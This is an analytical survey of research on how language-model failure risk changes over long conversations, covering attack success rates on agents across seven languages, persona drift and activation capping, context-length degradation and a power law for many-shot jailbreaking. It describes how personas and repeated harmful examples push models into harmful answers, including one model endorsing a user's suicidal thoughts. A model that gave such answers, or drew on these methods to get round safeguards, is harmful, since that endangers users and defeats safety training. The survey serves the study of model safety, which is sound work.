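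The Cox model is stratified by intent, so each harmful intent has its own baseline hazard. It therefore compares Telugu with English only within the same intent, and easy intents can't make one language look worse than another. The table gives the 95% intervals for the hazard ratios relative to English.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.73 to 1.38 | 0.84 to 1.29 |
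| French | 0.95 to 1.44 | 0.84 to 1.53 | 1.04 to 1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73 to 1.16 | 0.83 to 1.65 | 1.11 to 1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 1.95 | 0.94 to 1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80 to 1.35 | 0.79 to 1.47 | 1.18 to 2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44 to 0.74 | 0.87 to 1.69 | 0.72 to 1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, whereas about one would do so by chance alone. After a strict correction for 18 comparisons, only the intervals for Telugu on Qwen3-Next and Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash still exclude 1, with one above 1 and the other below. All six intervals for GPT-5.1 include 1, although several are wide enough to allow a hazard more than 50% higher than in English.

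The effect of language therefore varies by model. Earlier studies found that chatbots had weaker safeguards in languages with little training data, but Talokar and colleagues found no consistent pattern of this kind in agents. The three agents also performed harmless tasks about equally well in all seven languages, so weaker general ability in some languages doesn't seem to be hiding such a pattern.

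In the records that Talokar and colleagues examined, the lower ratios in languages other than English appeared to come mainly from clumsy tool use. The agent tried to help, but its output didn't meet the attacker's goal, so the attempt didn't count as a success. Qwen3-Next's low ratio for Telugu therefore doesn't mean that it refused more often. On a separate score that gives partial credit for harmful steps, it did slightly more harm in Telugu (74.1) than in English (72.6).

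Talokar and colleagues report no test of whether these ratios stay constant as the attempts go on. Their final success rates allow a rough check. On Qwen3-Next, attackers succeeded within ten strategies in 85.2% of cases in English and 80.1% in Telugu. The middle of the Telugu interval is about 0.57. If that ratio applied to all cases pooled together, the 14.8% that survived in English would correspond to this share in Telugu:

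0.148^0.57 ≈ 0.34

The success rate in Telugu would then be only 66%. The pooled ratio calculated from the actual rates is about 0.84. The same calculation for Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash gives about 1.28, compared with 1.57 in the middle of the interval.

In both cases the pooled ratio is closer to 1 than the ratio within intents. A mix of easy and hard requests would produce that gap even if each language had a constant effect. A language effect that fades with later strategies would also produce it. Estimating the ratio within intents separately for strategies 1 to 3 and 4 to 10 would help distinguish these explanations.

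That analysis would still not show whether the effect of language changes over the turns of a conversation. Every strategy starts with an empty history, so at the eighth strategy the agent has seen nothing of the previous seven. For a given request, there is no obvious reason for the effect to change between strategies, unless the later plans differ in quality. A constant ratio across strategies would therefore be unsurprising, and the effect could still double or disappear within one long conversation.

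Researchers could instead measure time in turns within each strategy, since an attempt can last up to ten turns. The current failure event doesn't suit that time scale well, because an attack succeeds only when the agent has completed every phase of a plan, so a three-phase plan can't succeed at the first turn in any language. A better event would be the first turn at which the agent carries out any harmful step.

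An average ratio can also hide differences between requests. For GPT-5.1, the success rate was between 44% and 53% in each of the seven languages, but 77% of the cases succeeded in at least one. Much of that increase may come from having seven times as many attempts. Some could also come from requests that the model handles safely in one language but not in another, since those differences would cancel out in the average.

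### Other recent studies

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) applied similar methods to three models and three categories of harmful request. One model's safeguards degraded rapidly under repeated attacks, while the other two showed steady, moderate vulnerability. If the first model's hazard rose from one attempt to the next and the others' did not, the hazard ratio between models changed over time. However, this preliminary study is about repeated attacks, and its main findings compare models rather than the early and late effects of a request's category.

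For language, *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of earlier and current turns. It tests six models that accept spoken input on 354 conversations in ten languages, presented both as speech and as text. For the two models whose performance dropped most with speech, the researchers replaced either the current spoken message or the earlier ones with exact transcripts. Replacing the earlier messages helped more in all ten languages. The strongest model on speech gained little from either change.

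This suggests that much of the damage at a late turn can come from input the model received several turns earlier, in any of the languages tested. But the earlier messages usually outnumber the current one, so replacing them corrects more of the input. The comparison also varies only where the poor input is, not the turn at which the model answers. Researchers would have to vary both to learn whether a language such as Telugu is a greater disadvantage at turn 10 than at turn 2.

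The questions and challenges in *Firm or Fickle?* would be a good starting point for such a test. Researchers could translate them, randomize the order of the challenges in each conversation, and run each question many times in each language. The random order would let them estimate the effects of language, type of challenge and turn separately. They would also need more than eight challenges, or harmless exchanges in between, to reach the lengths at which OpenAI reports its safeguards become less reliable.

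## How does the influence of a persona change over a conversation?

The word "persona" can refer to three things. A developer or user can assign the model a character in the opening prompt, such as a vampire or a strict tutor. Training gives the model a default character, usually a helpful AI assistant. Users also present characters of their own, such as an anxious student. Researchers can record the assigned persona and the user's persona at the first turn and treat them as ordinary risk factors. The default character can change during the conversation, and the other two personas may contribute to that change.

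Persona drift can therefore mean that a model slips out of either an assigned character or its default one. A model that stops playing a villain may become safer, while one that stops acting as a careful assistant may become more dangerous.

### Assigned characters fade

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of drift. They had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight turns. They wrote 100 system prompts, which assigned characters, languages, answer formats and other behaviours. Each prompt came with a test question and a short program that scored the reply from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the program estimated the probability that the reply was in French.

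Across 200 conversations with another chatbot, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less over the eight turns. It also began to follow the other chatbot's prompt, which it could infer only from the messages it received. To score turn 5, for example, the researchers replaced the fifth message to Llama with a test question and generated a new reply, leaving the original conversation unchanged.

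This experiment measures drift but not harm, since a reply in English counts against the model even if it is a good answer. The scores are also averages at each turn, so they don't show when each conversation first failed. But the researchers tested every conversation at every turn, so a change in which conversations remained can't explain the decline.

Li, Liu and colleagues proposed that models drift because they attend less to the system prompt as a conversation goes on. When a model generates a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. In 12 conversations with Llama 2 7B, they tracked the share of this weight that one head gave to the system prompt. The share dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed roughly level within each reply. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the share would have shrunk with every new token, including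 those in the model's own reply.

The 2024 paper describes drift and falling attention only as occurring together, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, a 2026 paper on the timing of reminders, still presents a causal link as a hypothesis. The 2024 paper also tested a remedy, split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power *k* between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the other tokens' share shrinks accordingly. Models then followed their prompts better but did somewhat worse on general knowledge. That fits the hypothesis, but extra attention could help even if falling attention did not cause the drift.

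Of two remedies that reduced general knowledge by similar amounts, split-softmax did better early in the conversation and repeating the system prompt did better later. An average over all turns would hide this difference.

### From drift to unsafe answers

Better evidence on failure comes from *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave seven models eight fictional characters and held conversations of more than 100 turns. Some were interviews about the character, and others consisted of everyday requests, such as recipes and travel plans. The models also answered the same user messages without a persona. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from start to end, and asked the same test questions at each point.

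The personas' influence weakened over the conversation, especially in conversations about everyday tasks. Answers to personality questions moved away from the persona's traits and toward those of the model without a persona. Larger models kept to their personas better but still drifted. By the final turn, the number of word patterns that distinguished replies with a persona from replies without one had fallen by 41%.

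At the start of the conversation, models with a persona were more likely to answer unsafe requests than models without one. As the conversation went on, they refused more of these requests and behaved more like the models without a persona. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, answered a question about causing pain at the start but refused it after 102 turns. If answering an unsafe request counts as failure, the persona's risk ratio fell toward 1, which would violate the proportional-hazards assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues' single odds ratio for child personas in the marshmallow study could hide a similar decline in the personas' effect.

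The early risk may be smaller than it looks, because any answer without an explicit refusal counted as compliance. For example, when a user asked how to "snipe" a politician, a model playing the hapless office manager Michael Scott talked about exposing the politician's lack of connection with people, and this was scored as a failure.

Each model also had only two conversations of each type per character, with the same user messages in different orders. Hundreds of test questions therefore shared the same two histories, and the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. A persona's effect could also fade for one type of failure and grow for another, since models with a persona increasingly refused harmless requests in the interviews.

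*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found a similar return to default behaviour over 100 turns. Sarcastic personas became less hostile, especially on the DeepSeek and GPT models, and cold personas became warmer on all three models tested. The study measured style rather than failure. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) suggests that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever training reinforced most.

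### The Assistant Axis

The default character can also drift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that character in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing text. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and generated 1,200 responses for each role. They averaged the activations separately for responses that adopted the role fully and those that adopted it only partly, so one role could yield two vectors.

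The main difference between these vectors was how much the role resembled an assistant. To measure this, the researchers calculated an Assistant Axis by subtracting the average vector for the roles a model had fully adopted from the average for its ordinary behaviour. Pushing activations toward the assistant end made models more resistant to prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers. Pushing them the other way made models more willing to claim a different identity.

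Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. The tested models stayed close to their default character when helping with coding and writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The averages for late in the conversation include only conversations that lasted that long, perhaps as few as ten in some cases. If conversations with little drift ended sooner, the average would move away from the assistant end even without any change in the remaining conversations. The case studies do show movement within a conversation, but the researchers chose them to illustrate such movement.

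A separate experiment tested whether position on the axis was related to harm. A first turn assigned a role and asked an unrelated question, and a second turn made a harmful request. The experiment used 2,750 first turns, each paired with 440 harmful requests. The further a first turn moved the model from its default character, the more often the model gave harmful answers at the second (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in size). Position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers between first turns. The role also mattered, because demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the default character.

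Limiting the movement also reduced harm. The method, activation capping, changes an activation vector *h* whenever its position on the axis *v* falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position, with *v* scaled to length 1. If the threshold is 5, the formula raises a position of 3 to 5 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. Applying this to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on the four ability tests.

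That figure comes from prompts with harmful personas, which had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. The same kinds of request without a persona produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time, so the personas multiplied the risk at least 14-fold. After a 60% cut, even a 65% rate would be 26%. In the case studies, capping also prevented harmful replies late in conversations, including one in which Llama had endorsed a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, but the case studies don't measure how the failure rate changes by turn.

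### Does the effect of topic grow?

If drift away from the assistant persona makes harmful replies more likely, emotional conversations should become riskier relative to coding ones as they go on. The hazard ratio for topic would then grow, violating the proportional-hazards assumption that it stays constant. The evidence is indirect because Lu and colleagues measured drift in 15-turn conversations but harm in two-turn ones, so they did not measure how the effect of topic on harm changed over a conversation.

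The growth might also come from what users say later in the conversation rather than from its length. The meaning of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply. In one case, Qwen played an information broker and consistently gave unethical advice. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, Qwen moved back to its normal range and refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

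This suggests that a model's character depends heavily on what it has just read. That would explain why everyday tasks weaken a vampire persona while a therapy-like conversation weakens the assistant persona. But a message about grief is also likely to come from a therapy-like conversation, so the earlier turns could still have an effect even though the message strongly predicts the model's character. Researchers could test for this effect by putting the same final message after different conversation histories.

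The proportional-hazards assumption may hold for some factors and not others. Suppose that each unit of distance from the assistant persona doubles the hazard, and that emotional conversations move one unit away every five turns while coding conversations don't move. The hazard ratio between emotional and coding conversations would be 2 at turn 5, 4 at turn 10 and 8 at turn 15, but the ratio for one unit of distance would be 2 throughout. An operator who can use the model's activations to measure distance could then give it the same weight at every turn, while an operator who knows only the topic would need a weight that changes over the conversation.

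The influence of the user's persona is harder to judge. Lu and colleagues wrote five user personas for each topic, so the emotionally vulnerable users appeared mainly in the emotional conversations, which makes the effect of the persona hard to separate from that of the topic. In *Firm or Fickle?*, describing the user as friendly lowered accuracy by a similar amount in all eight rounds. There is also less reason to expect a real user's persona to fade, because users can show it again in every message.

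### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. They measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token differed from those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They model the divergence D at each turn as:

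D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here *g* is the systematic change, η is random noise and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the original goal. If *g* lowers the divergence when it is high and raises it when it is low, the divergence moves toward a level where the average change is zero.

To look for such a pull, they fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

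D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t) + noise

A negative slope *b* suggests a pull back toward the equilibrium, which is at −a/b.

| Model | Slope | Equilibrium | Slope with reminders | Equilibrium with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

These slopes are weak evidence for a restoring force. If the divergence were random noise around a constant, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the expected slope would be −1. Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of that. The slope of −2.44 doesn't describe a stable equilibrium, because each deviation would be followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction.

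The fits also seem to use very little data. The rank correlations published with them are all multiples of 1/28, as they would be with seven data points, the number of changes from one turn to the next in an eight-turn conversation. With so few points, the method can easily miss slow growth. If the divergence rose without limit by a quarter of the noise's standard deviation per turn, it would be 12 standard deviations higher at turn 50 than at turn 2. But the slope over seven changes would be about −0.8, and the formula would still give a finite equilibrium.

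Dongre and colleagues also had models play customers in simulated shopping and airline conversations. The models' divergence from GPT-4.1 stayed within a narrow range, and reminders lowered the average by 6% to 12%. But stable divergence would not show that failures were stable, because a model can word its replies differently from GPT-4.1 without failing.

Much longer conversations support the idea of levelling off. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with AI agents, mostly for coding, with 28 to 2,484 user turns each. They copied each session at several points and asked the copy unrelated questions, such as its favourite programming language. Another model scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answers matched the tone of a standard assistant. The drift gap is the score after meaningless text of the same length minus the score after the real session.

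The gap was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly, by about 0.04 points between the first and last thirds of a session. Closer measurements early in one session showed that some models drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps. The average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 depending on which of five judges scored it. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most.

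Recent models differed widely in measurements from September 2026. The average gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and close to zero for GPT-6. These averages do not show whether the newer models' drift also levels off.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether models followed strict output formats, which is a clearer test of failure than asking for a favourite programming language. In 20 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 failed 18% of these tests both four fifths of the way through and up to 100 messages later. But its failure rate rose from 25% to 53% for YAML, a format for configuration files, and fell for the other three formats. YAML failures went from about as common as failures for CSV, a format for tables, to four times as common. This only hints that the effect of format changes, because there were 60 attempts per format at each point and the comparison was not planned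 in advance.

### A persona's hazard ratio at turns 2, 10 and 50

None of these studies estimated a persona's hazard ratio at turns 2, 10 and 50. The invented figures below show what different patterns would imply.

| Pattern | Turn 2 | Turn 10 | Turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fades completely | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.02 |
| Fades to a lasting effect of 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
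| Keeps growing | 1.2 | 2.5 | 95 |
| Grows, then levels off | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

In the fading patterns, the gap between the logarithm of the ratio and its final value halves every eight turns. In the growing pattern, the ratio rises by the same percentage each turn. In the last pattern, the gap between the logarithm of the ratio and its final value shrinks by a fifth each turn.

The results on unsafe requests are consistent with a fading effect for assigned personas, though they don't show whether it disappears completely. The effect in therapy-like conversations may follow one of the growing patterns, but it can't grow forever because a hazard can't exceed 100%. If an effect grows and then levels off, a single ratio can describe the later turns well, but an estimate from the first two turns would be too low.

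Short studies can't easily distinguish these patterns. By the earlier formula for statistical power, telling complete fading from a lasting effect would take about 760 failures around turn 10, where the ratios are 2.0 and 2.4. Around turn 50, it would take about 200, although collecting them could require many more conversations if failures are rare.

The number of turns may also be a poor measure of how much a persona's influence has faded. If the influence fades because newer messages crowd the persona out, a user could keep it strong by restating the persona every few turns. Researchers should therefore record when the persona last appeared, as well as the turn at which the model fails.

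## Does a longer context change which factors matter?

By turn 40, the model has more text to process than at the start of the conversation and usually more facts and requests to keep track of, and the information has arrived bit by bit, perhaps with corrections. If a topic or language hurts performance more at turn 40 than at turn 2, any of these differences could be the reason. An operator needs to know which, because summarizing a long history shortens it but doesn't reduce the number of things the user wants.

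### The same task in one message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) kept the task fixed and changed only how the information arrived. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one further fact per message. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the user has nothing left to add.

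Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average in these conversations than when they received the whole instruction at once. Splitting the instruction lost little information, since the models kept 95.1% of their original score when they got all the pieces as a list in one message.

The researchers ran each conversation ten times, which let them divide the drop into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, roughly its best run out of ten. Unreliability is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, so the models could still solve most of the tasks but often failed to.

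The second figure is less dramatic than it looks, because four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail. If a model's chance of solving a problem falls from 95% to 60%, its 90th percentile stays at 100 while its 10th percentile drops from 100 to 0. Unreliability then jumps from 0 to 100, although the only change is that failures are more common. Still, the result shows that failures were spread over many instructions, not just a few impossible ones. Sorting by difficulty is therefore probably a smaller problem here than in METR's data.

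In a smaller experiment, Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into two pieces, then three, and so on up to eight. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with two pieces than with one, but further splitting made no major difference. If each extra turn removed 30% of the remaining successes, only 8% would be left after eight turns (0.7⁷). The damage therefore doesn't seem to build up turn by turn, although longer conversations also gave the models more attempts at a correct answer, which could hide some of the damage.

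### Misread requests or old mistakes?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the experiment on four of the tasks with newer models. The average score of GPT-5.2 fell from about 91% to 48.5%, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 94.7% to 60.8%. (For GPT-5.2 with the whole instruction, the paper prints an average of 92.7%, but the four task scores give 91%.)

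They also put the pieces in a natural order, because they thought the original order could be illogical, for example by modifying a variable before defining it. GPT-4o-mini then scored 53.6%, up from 50.4% in the original experiment, so order explains little of its overall drop. Order may matter more for some tasks, since the score on database queries rose from 40.2% to 52.5%. A piece's position in the conversation could also matter, because Laban and colleagues found that models relied too much on the first and last turns and neglected those in between.

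Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to misread intent. In their account, a user's fragments are ambiguous, so the model guesses what an average user would want and then treats the next fragment as approval of that guess. To test this, they had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, using rules learned from earlier failures and successes. When the first model answered the rewritten request, scores rose by 20 to 24 points. A memory system that retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only 3 points, which suggests forgetting is not the main problem.

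But rewriting also removes the model's earlier replies, and this could explain much of the gain. One of the learned rules is that the second model should ignore the AI's responses. Laban and colleagues' results also suggest that the conversation history hurts performance. On the same four tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when a list of all the pieces was the only message, but 76.6% when the user restated all the pieces at the end of a split conversation. The last message contained the same information in both cases, so the earlier exchange seems to have lowered the score by about 14 points. For GPT-4o-mini, the drop was 18 points.

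GPT-4o-mini also scored higher with a plain list with no interpretation (84.4%) than with the rewritten requests (73.9%), although the two experiments used slightly different test sets. Ambiguity may well cause a model's first wrong guess, but once the user has supplied every piece, the wrong guesses still in the conversation seem to cause much of the harm.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), simulated users also change their minds. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% relative to single-turn versions of the same problems, with particularly large losses in search and software engineering. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 did worse as the number of changes rose from two to six. But the longer conversations also combined more kinds of change (new details, revised details and a switch to a different function), so the variety of changes, rather than the length, could explain the decline.

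### More text or more items

Extra text can lower a model's performance even within a single message. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports tests of five models on maths, question answering and coding, using inputs well within the length the models are supposed to handle. As the inputs grew longer, performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. The drop was similar when the evidence came immediately before the question, so the distance between them doesn't explain the loss either.

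The proposed remedy is to have the model recite the evidence before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one. This fits the GPT-4o result, in which restating every fact in the last message recovered only about half of the loss. An operator who repeats the important facts at turn 40 may still need to remove the earlier conversation.

The number of separate items may matter more than the amount of text. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave models many small tasks at once that the models do well individually. For example, to work out the overall sentiment of a batch of film reviews, a model had to judge each review. Performance declined slightly with about 20 to 100 items and collapsed with larger numbers. Both length and the number of items were associated with the decline, but the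 number of items had the stronger effect.

Accuracy on a whole batch would decline somewhat as the batch grew, even if no item became harder. Suppose a model handles each item correctly 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent. It would get all of 20 items right 90% of the time, all of 100 items 61% of the time and all of 1,000 items less than 1% of the time. To find out whether a long batch makes each item harder, researchers need the error rate per item as well as the accuracy of the final answer. Zhao's finding that longer lists of coefficients hurt Qwen3-8B's performance is some evidence that a long batch can make each item harder.

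Token counts could be a poor warning sign of failure, though they are easy to monitor. A model may be less likely to fail in a long chat about one document than in a much shorter one with thirty open requests.

### Tasks and models that change places

A rise in overall risk doesn't show whether the risk from every factor rises in proportion. We can check this for two factors, task type and choice of model, using the scores Laban and colleagues published. The table compares failure rates on database queries and maths problems, averaged over the 15 models.

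| | Whole instruction | List of pieces | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database failures | 12% | 19% | 64% |
| Maths failures | 13% | 14% | 40% |
| Ratio | 0.96 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Difference, percentage points | −0.6 | 5.3 | 24.7 |

Database and maths tasks were equally hard when given in one message, but all 15 models did worse on databases than on maths when the tasks were split into pieces over several turns. Rewording accounts for part of the change, since a gap already appears when the models get the pieces as a list. The three models Liu and colleagues tested show the same shift with the pieces in logical order. For GPT-5.2, database failures went from 0.7 to 1.7 times as common as maths failures.

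The choice of model, by contrast, mattered less over several turns. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, Llama 3.1 8B failed about nine times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro when both had the whole instruction at once (40% and 4%), but only 1.4 times as often over several turns (67% and 47%). A ratio has to shrink when failures become this common, but the difference also narrowed, from 36 points to about 20, and the odds ratio fell from 15 to 2.3.

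So moving from one message to several can change the order of the risks. A developer who ranked tasks by their failure rates on single prompts would check database work no more than maths, and would expect too much from switching to a stronger model. These figures are final results, so they can't show whether the ratios also change between turn 2 and turn 8.

### The gap between languages

*One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly how language and length interact. In its benchmark, ONERULER, models search texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in 26 languages. In the simplest task, a sentence hidden in a book assigns a "magic number" to a word. The model is asked for that number and may answer that none exists.

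Kim and colleagues compared accuracy in the five languages with the largest Wikipedias to accuracy in the five with the smallest. The gap roughly tripled, from 11 percentage points at 8,000 tokens to 34 points at 128,000.

The ratio of error rates may not have grown at all. If *e* is the error rate in the large-Wikipedia languages, in percent, the ratio is:

(e + gap) / e = 1 + gap/e

The ratio therefore rises only if *e* grows by a factor of less than 34/11 (about 3.1) between the shortest and longest texts. Kim and colleagues plot the error rates but don't give their values, so the table uses two invented cases, both with the published gaps.

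| | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First case: error rates | 3% and 14% | 6% and 40% |
| First case: ratio | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Second case: error rates | 3% and 14% | 15% and 49% |
| Second case: ratio | 4.7 | 3.3 |

In the second case, the odds ratio hardly changes (5.3 and 5.4). The effect of language would grow, shrink or stay the same, depending on the scale used to measure it. An operator who wants to know how many extra failures users will suffer should look at the difference, which grew in both cases.

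The paper does report accuracy by the language of the instructions. With an English text of 64,000 tokens, models averaged 91% with English instructions and 71% with Korean ones. The error rates were therefore 9% and 29%, a ratio of 3.2 and a difference of 20 points. With a Korean text of 128,000 tokens, models averaged 78% with English instructions and 61% with Korean ones. Those error rates were 22% and 39%, a ratio of 1.8 and a difference of 17 points. The two comparisons don't isolate the effect of length, because the texts also differ in language. But they show that a similar difference in error rates can produce a much lower ratio when errors are common.

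The effect of wording also depended on length. Adding a sentence that allowed the answer "none" lowered accuracy by 32% at 128,000 tokens, and Kim and colleagues note that it hurt accuracy mainly in long texts. In many of the errors, the model answered "none" even though the number was in the text.

The language gap doesn't widen with length on every task. When models had to list the ten most common words in a long list, the gap narrowed with length because they did badly in all languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning*, an earlier study, shows the same effect when models have more sentences to find. The best models had an accuracy of about 96% in English and 36% in Somali when the text contained one target sentence, but 40% and 0% when it contained three. The difference fell from 60 points to 40, and the ratio of Somali to English error rates fell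 from 16 to 1.7. Accuracy in Somali had reached zero and couldn't fall further, so the narrower gap doesn't show that language mattered less.

*ONERULER* uses a different book for each language, so some of the differences between individual languages, such as English ranking only sixth in the longer texts, could come from the books. Averaging over five languages reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

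The models are also old now. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark that tests GPT-5 and Grok 4, still shows that performance on long texts varies by language. Large open models matched closed ones in languages with plentiful training data but fell behind in the others. These results suggest that an operator's choice of model matters more in some languages than in others, though they don't show how the gap between open and closed models changes with text length.

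Remedies can also become less effective as the context grows. *COMPASS* (2026) describes a method of fine-tuning, or further training, on examples in many languages. On *ONERULER*, the improvements for individual languages shrank as the texts grew, and at 128,000 tokens they were negligible or negative. The training data contained no long texts. A developer who tested the method only on short prompts could easily overestimate its benefit late in a long chat.

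### From long prompts to late turns

A conversation takes many turns to reach these lengths. If each user message and its reply total 400 tokens, the conversation is at 16,000 tokens by turn 40 and reaches 128,000 only at turn 320. A widening gap at 128,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary chat at turn 40. It is more relevant to agents, which can read several long files in a few steps.

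Long prompts and long chats also contain different kinds of text. Most of the book in a search task is irrelevant to the question, whereas a chat's history usually bears on the next request. Late turns could therefore be easier than a long prompt, because the important facts come up repeatedly, or harder, because the history contains withdrawn instructions and the model's own wrong answers. Models' scores fell by more than a third in the split conversations even though most of these were short, so good results on long prompts don't guarantee good results over many turns.

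Languages also fill the context at different speeds. One Tamil document in *ONERULER* came to 42,124 tokens for Gemini and 103,990 for Qwen, because the two models divide text into tokens differently. Kim and colleagues gave every language the same number of tokens in their main tests, and reached similar conclusions when they used identical texts for each model. In a chat, however, a language that needs more tokens per sentence will reach any given length in fewer turns. If longer contexts cause more failures, that language will appear to fall further behind English with each turn, even if the gap between the two is the same at every token count.

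Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment, which is hard to do with ordinary chat logs because turns and tokens rise together. They could ask the same final question in two languages, after 2 or 20 turns, with harmless text added to bring the total to 8,000 or 64,000 tokens. They would write the earlier replies themselves, so that old mistakes don't differ between the eight combinations, and keep the number of open requests the same. If the language ratio changes with the tokens but not with the turns, a risk model for real chats should let the effect of language depend on the current token count. A separate weight for each turn would then work only for chats whose messages are about as long as those in the study.

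## Do repeated examples and a model's own earlier errors change later risk?

Some risk factors, such as the user's language, are present from the first message. Others only appear as a conversation goes on. At turn 1 a model has no earlier replies to imitate, no earlier mistakes and no notes from previous work, but by turn 40 it may have dozens. Its hazard can therefore depend on the history as well as on the starting factors *x*:

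h(t | x, everything up to turn t − 1)

The number of earlier mistakes has no hazard ratio at turn 1 because it is zero in every conversation. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that many safety failures depend on the state a conversation has reached, so tests of isolated messages can miss them.

The effect of earlier mistakes also depends on how researchers define failure. If any mistake counts as a failure, a conversation has no mistakes before its first failure, so there are none to affect the hazard. Earlier mistakes matter only if researchers keep scoring after the first failure or treat small mistakes as risk factors for a more serious one.

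### A power law in the number of examples

Language models pick up patterns from examples in their input without retraining, which researchers call in-context learning. To study how this interacts with safety training, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), varied the number of examples of an undesirable behaviour, such as insulting the user, and measured how likely a model was to behave the same way. On several tasks, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 consistently produced the behaviour.

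As the number of examples *n* grew, the negative log-probability of an undesirable reply fell along a power law:

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is 0 when the reply is certain and rises as the reply becomes less likely. C sets the level of the curve, α sets how quickly it falls, and K is the floor it approaches. If K is zero, taking logarithms again gives a straight line:

log(−log P) = log C − α log n

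On a plot with logarithmic axes, C therefore determines the height of the line and α determines its slope. If two models have parallel lines, the ratio of their negative log-probabilities is the same for any number of examples; otherwise, it changes as examples are added.

Both ordinary safety training and training that taught the model to respond well after up to ten bad examples raised the line but did not make it less steep. The slope did change with model size. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so comparing a large and a small model at five examples would be a poor guide to how they compare at 200.

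### Parallel lines are not proportional hazards

The plotted quantity is not a hazard, and the results look different when it is converted to probabilities. In the invented figures below, K is zero throughout, and the model without safety training has C = 4 and α = 0.5. Safety training doubles C and, in the last two columns, also halves α.

| Examples | No safety training | Trained, same slope | Ratio | Trained, flatter slope | Ratio |
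|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 55 | 0.03% | 55 |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 2.7 | 1.8% | 20 |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 1.3 | 14% | 5.8 |

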